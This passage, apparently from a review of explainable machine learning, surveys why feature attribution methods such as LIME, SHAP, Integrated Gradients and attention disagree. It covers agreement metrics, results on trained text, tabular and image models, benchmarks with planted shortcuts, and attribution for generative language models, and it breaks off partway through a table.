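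Sampling causes similar errors in Shapley values. If a program estimates them from 25 random orderings of the words, the score of "excellent" is the share of orderings in which it comes before "superb". In about 4% of runs, one of the two strong words drops below "decent" by chance. With 100 orderings this almost never happens. LIME has the same weakness. Its linear model can overfit to a small number of perturbations, and Han and colleagues know of no implementation that holds back samples to check the fit. The clearest case is C-LIME and SmoothGrad, which have the same expected scores when they use the same noise, so any gap between them is sampling error.

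Sarpong and Commey propose a protocol for telling these cases apart:

1. Check that both methods explain the same output, such as the probability or the raw score of one class, and divide the input into the same features.
2. Compare their value functions and baselines.
3. Measure the approximation error of each method against a run with a much larger budget.
4. Report a substantive disagreement only if the first three steps have not accounted for it.

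They add a ten-item checklist for published studies, which includes the number of samples, the random seeds and any rescaling of scores before display. The third step is the most useful in practice because it needs no theory and a developer can do it on a single review.

The principle goes too far in one respect. Two exact methods that shared every setting would usually compute the same thing, leaving no disagreement to interpret, but disagreement under different settings can be informative. In the three-word model, leave-one-out accounts for only 0.3 of the 1.3 points, while Shapley values account for all of them. The missing point belongs to "excellent" and "superb" jointly, so a developer who sees both lists has good reason to suspect that the two words are redundant. Neither list shows this alone. The two methods would have agreed if the model had no interactions.

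A method can be wrong for a user's question even if it correctly measures something else. If a moderator wants to know whether the verdict would stay the same without the word "excellent", leave-one-out gives the right answer, and a Shapley value of 0.5 could mislead. If the moderator wants to know whether the verdict depends on strong praise of any kind, the two zeros from leave-one-out are the misleading scores.

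## Measurements of disagreement on trained models

The three-word model proves that two correct methods can reverse each other's rankings, but it doesn't show how often this happens on trained networks. To measure this, researchers run several methods on the same predictions, score how well each pair of lists matches, and average the scores over many inputs. The averages depend heavily on how they score the match.

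### Scoring the agreement between two lists

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, define four measures for the top $k$ features, which they based on interviews with data scientists. The top features are those with the largest scores in absolute value, whatever their sign. If $T_a$ and $T_b$ are the top $k$ features under methods $a$ and $b$, then

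$$\text{feature agreement} = \frac{|T_a \cap T_b|}{k}$$

The other three measures also divide by $k$ but count fewer features. Sign agreement counts a shared feature only if both methods give it the same sign. Rank agreement counts it only if it has the same position in both lists, and signed rank agreement requires both conditions.

In the review "The film is not bad", leave-one-out gave "not" 0.76 and "bad" 0.40, while their Shapley values were 0.33 and −0.03. If the other words score 0, then with $k = 2$ feature agreement and rank agreement are both 1, but sign agreement and signed rank agreement are both 0.5, because the two methods give "bad" opposite signs.

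Rank agreement is strict. If one method ranks "not", "bad", "film" and another ranks "film", "not", "bad", their feature agreement at $k = 3$ is 1 and their rank agreement is 0, although both place "not" above "bad". By chance alone, two random orderings of $n$ features have an average feature agreement of $k/n$ and an average rank agreement of $1/n$, so the same value can mean different things for a loan application with seven features and a sentence with forty words.

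Other measures use the complete lists. Kendall's $\tau$ goes through every pair of features and checks whether both methods put the pair in the same order. If $C$ pairs are in the same order and $D$ pairs are in opposite orders,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

It runs from −1 to 1 and averages 0 for unrelated orderings. Without ties, the share of pairs in the same order is $(1+\tau)/2$, which Krishna and colleagues use as a measure in its own right under the name pairwise rank agreement. Spearman's $\rho$ uses the difference $d_i$ between the two ranks of each feature:

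$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Pearson's $r$ compares the scores themselves, here $a_i$ and $b_i$ with means $\bar a$ and $\bar b$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)(b_i - \bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2 \,\sum_i (b_i - \bar b)^2}}$$

Multiplying one list by a positive constant leaves $r$ unchanged, so it can compare methods whose scores have different scales.

### Rank correlation and the unimportant words

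Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022), in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, constructed an example in which these measures come apart. Two methods explain a positive verdict on a short review:

| | The | old | Japanese | movie | Rashomon | is | great |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| Method B | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.80 |

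Both methods give "great" by far the highest score. The other six words have scores close to zero, and the two methods rank them in opposite orders. Of the 21 pairs of words, the 6 that include "great" are in the same order and the other 15 are reversed, so $\tau = (6 - 15)/21 = -0.43$. The squared rank differences add up to 70, which gives $\rho = -0.25$. Pearson's $r$ is 0.99.

Most people would say that these two explanations agree, and Jukić and colleagues recommend Pearson's coefficient for this reason. But it has the opposite weakness, because a single large score can hide disagreement among the others. Without "great", the two lists have an $r$ of −1. Method A ranks "is" second and method B ranks "The" second, which a correlation of 0.99 does not reveal. When the important words change places, the coefficients do not conflict. For leave-one-out and Shapley values on the three-word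 model, Pearson's $r$ and the tie-adjusted version of Kendall's $\tau$ are both −1.

Jukić and colleagues also note that Pearson's coefficient, $r$, was consistently higher than Kendall's, $\tau$, on trained models, and they take the higher values as the better estimate of agreement. This argument is weak because the two coefficients have different scales. On sentences from film reviews, the averages over pairs of methods were $r = 0.65$ and $\tau = 0.50$ for a BiLSTM, an older type of network that reads the words one at a time in both directions, and $r = 0.28$ and $\tau = 0.15$ for DistilBERT, a small transformer. For two normally distributed variables, $\tau = (2/\pi)\arcsin r$, so these values of $r$ would correspond to $\tau = 0.45$ and $\tau = 0.18$. Attribution scores are not normally distributed, but the comparison suggests that most of the gap between the coefficients comes from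 their different scales. Under either coefficient, the methods agree much less on the transformer.

### The debate over attention

Neely and colleagues recount how researchers began to use agreement as a test of quality during a dispute about attention weights. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace compared the attention weights of BiLSTM classifiers with gradient times input and leave-one-out. They found weak Kendall correlations and concluded that attention weights do not explain predictions. They assumed that a faithful explanation would rank the words much as other methods do.

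Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in the same year with *Attention is not not Explanation*, objecting to this approach. One check associated with their reply replaces the learned attention weights with uniform ones. If the model stays just as accurate, it did not need the learned weights for the task, and they could hardly explain much. In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) ran this check on the same kind of BiLSTM that Jain and Wallace had used. On long film reviews, it was 87.4% accurate with uniform weights and 87.2% with learned ones. DistilBERT did depend on its learned attention weights in some tasks. On MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, its accuracy was 77.9% with learned weights and 59.9% with uniform ones.

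Other researchers had meanwhile used agreement with other methods as evidence for their own. Abnar and Zuidema, for example, supported one of their ways of tracing attention by showing that it correlated better with the effect of blanking out words. Such agreement is evidence only if the methods used as the standard are dependable, and dependable methods should at least agree with one another.

### Two architectures and five datasets

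Neely and colleagues tested this in the 2021 paper and extended the analysis in 2022. They trained a BiLSTM and DistilBERT on five datasets. For SST-2, which contains single sentences from film reviews, and IMDb, which contains longer reviews, the models classify the text as positive or negative. For MultiNLI and SNLI, they predict whether one sentence follows from another, and for Quora Question Pairs, whether two questions are duplicates. For each combination of architecture and dataset, Neely and colleagues trained three models from different random seeds and explained 500 random test inputs per model.

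They applied LIME, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and two approximations of Shapley values, Grad-SHAP (based on Integrated Gradients) and Deep-SHAP (based on DeepLIFT). For attention scores, they used raw weights for the BiLSTM and attention rollout for DistilBERT. The table gives the mean Kendall correlation over all tokens for some of the pairs.

| Pair of methods | SST-2, BiLSTM | SST-2, DistilBERT | MultiNLI, BiLSTM | MultiNLI, DistilBERT |
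|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention and Integrated Gradients | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Attention and LIME | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| LIME and Integrated Gradients | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| LIME and DeepLIFT | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.87 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.48 |
| DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP | 0.87 | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
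| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.18 |

A correlation of 0.05 means that two methods rank a pair of words in the same order about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. LIME and Integrated Gradients agree on 64% of pairs for DistilBERT on SST-2. Even Integrated Gradients and its SHAP variant agree on only 75%.

Neely and colleagues report a mean correlation among the non-attention methods of 0.43 on the BiLSTM and 0.11 on DistilBERT, excluding comparisons between a method and its own SHAP variant. The mean correlation between attention and the other methods was 0.18 on the BiLSTM and 0.17 on DistilBERT. Attention was therefore the outlier on the BiLSTM. On DistilBERT, however, the other methods agreed with attention slightly more than with one another, so rejecting attention for low agreement would mean rejecting all of them.

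The correlations also varied with the task, mainly on the BiLSTM, where the average over all methods was 0.42 for single texts and 0.23 for pairs of texts. On DistilBERT, the correlations were weak for both.

Some of this disagreement is probably estimation error. Grad-SHAP averages gradients at random points between a baseline and the input, so with a single baseline it estimates Integrated Gradients. The correlation of 0.97 between the two methods on the BiLSTM fits this well. On DistilBERT the correlation was only 0.50, which suggests that at least one of the two estimates was noisy. That much noise would also lower the noisy method's correlations with other methods. Rerunning each method with a much larger budget, a step from Sarpong and Commey, would show how much of the disagreement remains.

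The fall from 0.87 to 0.05 between Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT may also be due to attention layers, which multiply activations together. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule does not cover this multiplication, so implementations have to handle it another way.

### Why agreement is a poor test of quality

Neely and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop evaluating explanations by how well they agree. They argue that no method is an obvious standard if the established ones do not correlate with one another, and that rank correlation can be low even when the explanations look alike. In one SST-2 sentence, nearly every method gave the word "technically" a high score, yet the average Kendall correlation was 0.01.

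Their third reason is that grading by agreement assumes a single ideal ranking. If two words together make one sentence contradict another, it is unclear which word should rank first. A ranking also records only a small part of how the model behaves, so several rankings may be equally faithful.

By contrast, Jukić and colleagues hold that a trained model can have only one ranking of feature importance for a decision, so disagreement proves that at least one method is unfaithful. The three-word model is a counterexample, since leave-one-out and Shapley values are both exact there but measure different things. Jukić and colleagues concede that judging methods by their agreement assumes most of them are close to the truth, which nobody can verify, and they would use agreement only alongside other tests.

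High agreement also proves little about whether the attributions are correct, since two methods can mislead in the same way, as Integrated Gradients and Shapley values do on the three-word model. The highest correlations in the table are between methods built on the same calculation, and such methods can share the same errors.

In 2021, Neely and colleagues pointed to diagnostic tests of the methods instead. In 2022, they also suggested that people check whether an explanation matches their intuition for the task. This checks whether the explanation is plausible, but a faithful explanation would fail it if the model relied on a header word such as "Posting".

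### News topics, tabular data and images

Neely and colleagues studied only text. Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, KernelSHAP, the plain gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad on three kinds of data. For methods that depend on sampling, they either drew samples until the scores stopped changing much or used far more samples than earlier work had recommended, so sampling error should explain less of their results.

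For text, they trained an LSTM, a recurrent network like the one above, to sort sentences from the AG News collection into four topics. With $k = 11$, about a quarter of an average sentence, rank agreement and signed rank agreement were below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. Random orderings would give a feature agreement of about 0.25 and a rank agreement of about 0.02, so the methods did better than chance but seldom gave a word the same rank. Gradient-based methods agreed more among themselves, with a feature agreement of 0.61 between the plain gradient and gradient times input. LIME's average rank correlation with the other methods was 0.27, and KernelSHAP's was 0.11.

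The tabular data were COMPAS, with seven features of 4,937 criminal defendants, and German Credit, with twenty features of 1,000 loan applicants. On a neural network trained on COMPAS, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for multiple defendants. The plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but the first two methods agreed little with the second two. Han and colleagues' framework predicts this pattern, because only gradient times input and Integrated Gradients multiply the gradient by the feature's value.

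Feature agreement was comparatively high on COMPAS, but Krishna and colleagues computed it for the top five of only seven features. Any two sets of five out of seven share at least three, so the measure cannot fall below 0.6, and random orderings would average 0.71. They count a value below 0.75 as a non-trivial disagreement, a threshold only slightly above the random average. Some measures were lower on German Credit, which Krishna and colleagues suggest may be partly because it has more features.

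On both tabular datasets, the attribution methods disagreed at least as much on the neural network as on logistic regression. Krishna and colleagues infer that disagreement may grow with model complexity, and the difference between the BiLSTM and DistilBERT is consistent with this.

For images, Krishna and colleagues used ResNet-18, a standard image classifier. LIME and KernelSHAP scored whole segments of each image and agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90 and a feature agreement of 0.95. The gradient-based methods scored single pixels, and the rank correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001. They suggest that the size of the features could explain the difference. The comparison can't establish this, because the methods differed as well as the features. Still, an agreement figure is hard to interpret without knowing what counted as a feature.

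### Summaries of news articles

Summarisation models output text rather than a class. In *Explainable News Summarization*, Aswani and Shetty (2024) used attention, DeepLIFT, LIME and Grad-SHAP to explain BART's summaries of 500 BBC articles and PEGASUS's summaries of 500 longer articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. They combined the token scores into one score for each sentence of the article.

On the BBC articles, attention and DeepLIFT agreed most, with a Spearman correlation of 0.64. LIME had a correlation of 0.10 with attention and 0.15 with Grad-SHAP. On the longer articles, the correlation between attention and DeepLIFT fell to 0.38. The highest correlation for any pair was 0.44, between attention and Grad-SHAP. Aswani and Shetty attribute the lower agreement to longer and more complex texts, though the summarising model was also different.

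They also report that feature agreement rises steadily with $k$, reaching 0.75 for attention and DeepLIFT at $k = 11$ on the BBC articles and 0.6 on the longer ones. Much of this rise would occur by chance. The BBC articles average 431 words, or about 22 sentences at 20 words each, so two random orderings would share about half of their top 11 sentences. For the longer articles, which average 760 words, the expected overlap is about 0.3. Rank correlation does not have this problem, and by that measure agreement did fall.

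Attention is an outlier on the BiLSTM but belongs to the best-matched pair on BART. LIME agrees fairly well with Integrated Gradients on the BiLSTM but with almost no other method on the BBC summaries. A developer therefore cannot use a published table of agreement to predict which methods will agree on a different model or task.

### Which inputs show the most disagreement

All of these figures are averages over inputs. Choosing a method separately for each input also requires knowing which inputs the methods disagree on most. One would expect these to be difficult inputs, where the model's predictions are uncertain.

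Jukić and colleagues saved the model's predictions over five rounds of training and sorted the inputs by how often the model had classified them correctly. They counted inputs classified correctly all five times as easy to learn, those never classified correctly as hard to learn, and those classified correctly two or three times as ambiguous. The table gives the average Pearson correlation between DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients and their two SHAP variants.

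| Dataset | Easy | Ambiguous | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUBJ (subjective or objective film snippets) | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| SST-2 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| TREC (types of question) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| IMDb | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.36 |

Agreement was highest on ambiguous inputs in all four datasets. It was lowest on easy inputs in three of them, and about the same on easy and hard inputs in the fourth, TREC.

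To explain this, Jukić and colleagues examined the model's internal representation of each text. The more confident the model was, the less this representation changed with small changes to the word embeddings ($r = -0.39$) and the closer the nearest other text was ($r = -0.53$). They suggest that an easy input contains plenty of evidence for its class, so small changes hardly affect the prediction and gradient-based methods have little information to use. An ambiguous input is near the boundary between classes, where small changes matter and the important words are easier to identify. This hypothesis fits the mathematics. A review with both "excellent" and "superb" is easy to classify, and the methods disagreed on the three-word model because those words are redundant.

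Another group of studies links disagreement to poor model performance. In *Exploring the Relationship Between Feature Attribution Methods and Model Performance*, Silva, Silva and Nonato (2024) trained small neural networks to predict whether students would succeed, using data on 269 students from an online learning system and 132 students of introductory programming. They saved each network at many points during training and applied nine attribution methods at each point. The methods agreed more as the networks got better at separating successful from unsuccessful students. The Spearman correlation between performance and agreement, computed for each measure of agreement and each $k$, exceeded 0.8 in 87.5% of cases on the programming data and 79% on the other dataset.

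These correlations are high, but the test sets contained only about 20 and 40 students. Performance and agreement may also both rise simply because training continues. A network that has barely begun to learn responds weakly to every feature, and methods could disagree about it for reasons unrelated to the quality of a finished model. Neely and colleagues found the reverse relationship when they compared finished models. DistilBERT was more accurate than the BiLSTM on all five datasets, but the non-attention methods agreed with each other far less on DistilBERT.

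Silva, Guardieiro and colleagues (2025), in *Visagreement*, built a tool that shows where methods agree and disagree on tabular data, and they compared individual inputs. *Visual Analytics for Guiding Feature Attribution Method Selection*, by Silva, summarises the three case studies from *Visagreement*, which covered seven datasets. Various models performed significantly worse on the inputs with the most disagreement than on those with the least. Disagreement was also disproportionately common for inputs of the negative class. It did not correlate with either of two measures of explanation quality, and no particular features consistently caused it.

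The findings of Jukić and colleagues are compatible with those of the 2024 study of students. Jukić and colleagues compare inputs to a single model, while the 2024 study compares versions of a model, so agreement could rise as a model improves and still be lower on its easy inputs. The case studies in *Visagreement* are harder to reconcile with Jukić and colleagues. In three of the four text datasets, the methods agreed more on inputs that the model always got wrong than on inputs it always got right, while on tabular data they agreed least where the model did badly. The studies differ in their data, methods and measures of agreement, and any of these could explain the conflicting results. Until someone applies both analyses to the same models, disagreement is not a dependable sign that a prediction is wrong. It is not a dependable sign of a poor explanation either, since Silva found no link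 between disagreement and the measures of explanation quality.

### Text generated by language models

These measurements come from older or very small models. DistilBERT, BART and PEGASUS date from 2019 and 2020, ResNet-18 is older, and transformers have largely replaced recurrent networks. The reported correlations should not be assumed to hold for current large language models, which generate text one token at a time.

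Sarpong and Commey note that, for large language models, a user first has to decide what counts as the prediction, which could be a single token, a whole sequence or the correctness of an answer. The features could be tokens, sentences or retrieved documents. Integrated Gradients also takes a great deal of computation when each of its many steps is a pass through a model with a trillion parameters. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) adds that noise can accumulate over the steps of generation, and that the distribution of scores can vary substantially between methods.

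Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, argues that scores for generated text have no fixed meaning until the user has specified an "attribution contract" of five things: the quantity to explain, what stays fixed, the target output, the process of generation and the features that may receive a score. Suppose a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir", and a user asks for an explanation of "noir". The model generated "Le chien est", but those words are also part of its input when it produces "noir". They help to predict that an adjective will follow, so they can rightly receive high scores. But if the user wants to know which word of the prompt led to "noir", only the prompt should receive scores, and "black" should receive the highest.

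Nguyen tested OLMoE-1B-7B, an open language model, on 120 factual questions with answers of up to 16 tokens, using Integrated Gradients throughout. When all earlier tokens could receive scores, the model's own generated words took 29% of the total absolute score, the question 25%, the system prompt 10%, and the chat template's formatting tokens 36%. Someone investigating a false statement in a summary might conclude from such scores that the source document had little to do with it. Nguyen calls this inference the self-attribution fallacy, because the scores explain the next token given everything before it, not the document's influence on the summary.

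Holding the generated words fixed and scoring only the prompt also changed the ranking of the prompt's tokens. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.63, and they shared on average 56% of their top five tokens. Explaining a token's probability instead of its raw score gave a correlation of 0.62, and explaining the probability instead of its logarithm gave 0.47. These figures come from one method applied to one model. Two methods could therefore appear to disagree about a generated answer only because their software explains different quantities.

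A further experiment concerns the architecture of OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model. Some of its layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. The router may choose different experts at different points along the path that Integrated Gradients follows, which can make the output jump. Suppose the output is 0 for the first half of the path, jumps to 1 when the router switches experts, and stays there. The slope is 0 on both sides of the jump, so the scores add up to 0 although the output has risen by 1.

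Nguyen measured the gap between the sum of the scores and the actual change in output, as a percentage of that change. On 60 questions the median gap was 56% with 20 steps, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200, so Sundararajan and colleagues' advice to add steps when the scores miss their total does not work reliably here. When Nguyen made the router keep the experts it had chosen for the real input, the median gap fell from 37% with 50 steps to 17% with 200. But fixing the experts means that, away from the real input, the scores no longer describe the model as it normally runs.

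By contrast, the gap generally shrank with more steps in a masked-diffusion language model, which starts from a masked text, fills it in over several rounds, and keeps the choices it makes during generation. In one version, the gap fell from 26% with 128 steps to 18% with 256. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the generation process.

Nguyen notes that the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues does not cover Integrated Gradients on the mixture-of-experts model, because the theorem assumes that the scores add up correctly, which they don't on this model. That is no reason to trust the scores more, but they were still useful for finding important tokens. Ranking tokens by score beat random orderings for 91% of the generated tokens when tokens were deleted in order, and for 78% when they were restored in order. The size of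 the error in the scores' sum was only weakly related to how well the ranking did, with correlations of −0.26 and −0.22.

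## Experiments in which the correct attribution is known

To test attribution methods against a known correct answer, some researchers arrange in advance what a model has to rely on, then check whether each method finds it. They may plant a feature in a real dataset or generate the data from a known formula. *XAI-Units* (2025) instead uses small networks built by hand rather than trained, so that how each one behaves is known.

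### Forcing a model to use a planted feature

Adding a feature that predicts the label is not enough. If every X-ray from a cancer centre carries a watermark, a model may use the watermark, the medical signs or both, so a method that ignores the watermark may be right. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, remove this ambiguity in two steps:

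1. **Label reassignment.** Keep each example's label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise. A two-class model that uses only the original features then has an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r, 1-r)$. With $r = 0.5$ the labels are random and the original features are useless.
2. **Input manipulation.** Change part of the input according to its new label, for example by adding a watermark to every image that is now positive.

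A model whose accuracy is clearly above the limit must be using the manipulation. In their experiments, with $r = 0.5$ and 200 test images, a model that ignored the manipulation would have a probability below $10^{-43}$ of reaching 95% accuracy by luck.

The correct region includes every place where a manipulation could have appeared. Suppose positive images have a watermark at the top and negative ones at the bottom. A model may call an image negative because the top edge is empty, and a high score for that empty edge is then correct. Zhou and colleagues measure the share of the total absolute score that falls inside the region $F$:

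$$\text{Attr\%}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |\phi_i|}{\sum_{i} |\phi_i|}$$

With random labels and an accurate model, this share should be close to 100% however small the region is.

In one experiment, researchers trained 100 image classifiers to tell similar bird species apart, using images with planted artefacts such as watermarks, blurring and shifts in hue. For the 70% of runs with an accuracy above 95%, they measured the share of attribution that fell on the artefact's region. They tested the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, LIME, SHAP and GradCAM, which scores image regions using gradients at a late layer. No method consistently came close to 100%. SHAP did best, averaging 69% for regions that covered 40% of the image, where random scores would have given 40%. For most combinations of method and artefact, the share did not clearly rise during training, even as the model came to depend on the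 artefact.

The methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. LIME, for example, can mask a watermark in an image but can't easily add a missing one. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, found a similar gap inside a language model, GPT-2 Small. They compared sentences that differed only by known sentiment words and used SHAP to score the model's internal features. SHAP identified the affected features with an accuracy score of 0.79 for inserted words and 0.52 for deleted ones, where 0.5 is chance.

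If $r$ is above 0.5, the original image also helps to predict the label, and the correct split is less obvious. Zhou and colleagues calculate it using Shapley values, which divide the gain in accuracy between the planted and the original features. For a perfect classifier, the planted feature raises accuracy by 0.5 if added first and by at least $1 - r$ if added second. Its share of the total gain is therefore at least $1.5 - r$, or 70% when $r = 0.8$. Many scores fell below this bound. The share should also fall as $r$ rises, but even SHAP's scores did so only for watermarks, not for the other artefacts.

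### Attention and rationales in beer reviews

For text, Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. A BiLSTM with attention reached over 97% accuracy, which it could only do by using the articles. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention. Their share of the attention averaged 10.3% over 11 training runs.

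In a harder version, only the articles in one half of the review depended on the label. The articles in the other half were all "a" or all "the", chosen at random. When the second half was the informative one, its articles received on average 12.0% of the attention and the uninformative ones about 12.6%. Information about the articles had probably spread to the vectors at other positions, so the model may have used those vectors instead. Even so, the attention weights were nearly useless for finding the words that decided the label.

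Rationale models did better. They contain a selector, which picks some of the words, and a classifier, which sees only those words. In the simple version of the task, the selected words were almost exactly the articles, except in one model that had to select very few words and tended to pick the first ones in the review. In the harder version, the models still selected almost only articles, but one trained by reinforcement learning left out some informative articles and included uninformative ones. The classifier may also ignore some of the selected words, and a reader can't tell which.

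### Shortcut words

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) ask which attribution method a developer should trust when looking for shortcuts, meaning simple rules that a model has picked up from its training data. Their example is a film review containing the name "Eastwood", scored for a classifier built on BERT, an early transformer. The length of the gradient gave the name the highest score in the sentence, gradient times input and LIME gave it the lowest, and Integrated Gradients gave it a middling one.

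Bastings and colleagues invented tokens that occur nowhere in the original texts and inserted them into copies of real examples, which enlarged each dataset by 20%. In the simplest shortcut, one token determines the label. In the second, that token determines the label only if another invented token is also present. In the third, the label depends on which of two tokens comes first. They then checked that the models had learned the rule. On test sets in which every text contained a shortcut, models trained on the mixed data were at least 99.7% accurate, while models trained on the original data were 50% accurate.

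Their main measure is precision, the share of the shortcut's one or two tokens that a method ranks at the top. The table shows its average over three shortcuts and three datasets: SST-2, IMDb and a collection of toxic comments.

| Method | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 0.61 | 0.98 |
| Mean of the gradient's components | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| Gradient times input | 0.82 | 0.44 |
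| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Integrated Gradients, padding baseline | 0.82 | 0.36 |
| Integrated Gradients, unknown-word (LSTM) or mask (BERT) baseline | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| LIME, 3,000 samples | 0.85 | 0.83 |

The length of the gradient is nearly perfect on BERT and mediocre on the LSTM, while gradient times input is mediocre on BERT and nearly perfect on the LSTM. LIME is the safest choice for someone who can't test both gradient methods. Small settings matter as much as the choice of method. For example, taking the mean of the gradient's components instead of its length lowered precision on BERT from 0.98 to 0.42. Raising the number of steps in Integrated Gradients from 100 to 1,000 changed little, so its poor results on BERT probably aren't due to too few steps.

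A method that did well on an easy shortcut could still do poorly on harder ones. On the LSTM, gradient times input found every single-token shortcut, but its precision fell to 0.35 on long film reviews when the token mattered only if another was also present. All these figures come from one training run per model. The plain gradient also recovered planted words fairly well in two of the three designs in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022), although it ranked near the bottom on most measures that need no planted answer.

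### Two meanings of "correct"

In a later benchmark, *GECOBench* (Wilming, Schulze and colleagues, 2024), a different method, Integrated Gradients, scored best on BERT. Wilming and colleagues wrote male, female and non-binary versions of 1,610 sentences from plot summaries of classic novels. A classifier has to tell the versions apart, and the altered words, such as "she" and "her", count as the correct attribution. LIME and Grad-SHAP also scored higher than the remaining methods on BERT, but gradient times input was best on a small attention model trained from scratch. The scores also depended on which layers of BERT the researchers retrained, even when accuracy hardly changed.

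The conflict with Bastings and colleagues may come partly from the measure Wilming and colleagues use, which is the share of the total score that falls on the altered words. The length of the gradient is positive for nearly every word, so "she" can have the highest score even when most of the total falls on other words.

The two groups also define a correct attribution differently. Wilming and colleagues count a word as important if it is statistically associated with the label, and they acknowledge that this describes the data and not necessarily the model. On BERT, a fixed list of correlations between words and labels, computed without the model, scored higher than every attribution method, so the benchmark is a weak test of faithfulness to the model.

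The two definitions conflict for suppressor variables, the subject of *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021). Suppose one feature is a signal plus noise and a second feature is only the same noise. A good model subtracts the second from the first. Crediting the second feature is an error under the data-based definition because it has no association with the label, yet every prediction the model makes depends on it.

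*The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) describes a related problem. A trained network may not have learned the rule that generated its data, in which case the evaluation counts the model's error against the explanation. *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth* (2023) also advises caution with synthetic answers. The accuracy checks by Zhou and colleagues and by Bastings and colleagues largely address this problem.

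An earlier image benchmark tests only relative importance. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, pasted objects such as dogs into 100,000 images of scenes and trained one classifier to name the object and another to name the scene. Removing the objects reduced the object classifier's accuracy from 91% to chance but did not reduce the scene classifier's, so a method should score the object higher for the object classifier. GradCAM did this best among the methods that score pixels. GradCAM and the plain gradient were also least likely to highlight an object that did not matter, but the plain gradient showed little contrast between the two classifiers. Yang and Kim concede that success on this benchmark does not guarantee success on natural images, though they expect a method that fails an easy test to fail harder ones.

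### How the baseline changes which features look relevant

With simulated data, the researcher knows how much each feature contributes, and not only which features matter. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, begin with

$$Y = X_1 + X_2 + X_3^2 + X_4 + \text{noise}$$

where the averages of the four features are 0, 2, 0.5 and 0.4. Take an input with the values (1, 2, 1, 1) and a network that has learned the formula perfectly. The scores are then:

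| Method | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $X_3$ | $X_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Gradient times input | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline of zeros | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline of averages | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| Shapley values, averaged over the data | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |

$X_2$ ranks first with a baseline of zeros and last with a baseline of averages. It contributes 2 to the output, which is also its average contribution. The formula has no interactions, so the choice of baseline alone can reverse a ranking.

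In their larger simulations, Koenen and Wright trained 200 networks per setting and compared each feature's scores with its true effects over 1,000 test inputs. They used Pearson's correlation, which ignores constant shifts like those a change of baseline causes here. Scores from Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and Shapley-based methods correlated closely with the true effects when the data had standard scaling. Gradient times input had trouble with non-linear effects. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad inevitably failed because the slope of a linear effect is the same for every input.

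The ranking of the methods changed when the task was to separate ten relevant features from ten irrelevant ones. For linear effects, the plain gradient was almost perfect, and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of averages was clearly weaker. With that baseline, Integrated Gradients gives a score near zero to a relevant feature whose value is average, while the gradient still shows that the feature matters.

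Koenen and Wright conclude that different baselines are the main cause of disagreement. This holds for their data, which have no correlated features and none of the interactions that cause disagreement in the three-word model.

### Sequences with nothing to explain

Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, include a dataset in which every text is a random sequence of 20 periods and commas with a random label. Neither the symbols nor their positions predict the label, so over many texts an unbiased method should rank each position as most important equally often. They fine-tuned BERT and ModernBERT, a 2024 successor, ten times each and applied six attribution methods. As expected, the models did no better than chance.

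The table gives two distances for each method, each ranging from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap). The first measures how far the method's picks are from being spread evenly across positions. The second is the method's average distance from the other five methods. Partition SHAP estimates Shapley values for nested groups of tokens.

| Method | BERT: from even | BERT: from others | ModernBERT: from even | ModernBERT: from others |
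|---|---|---|---|---|
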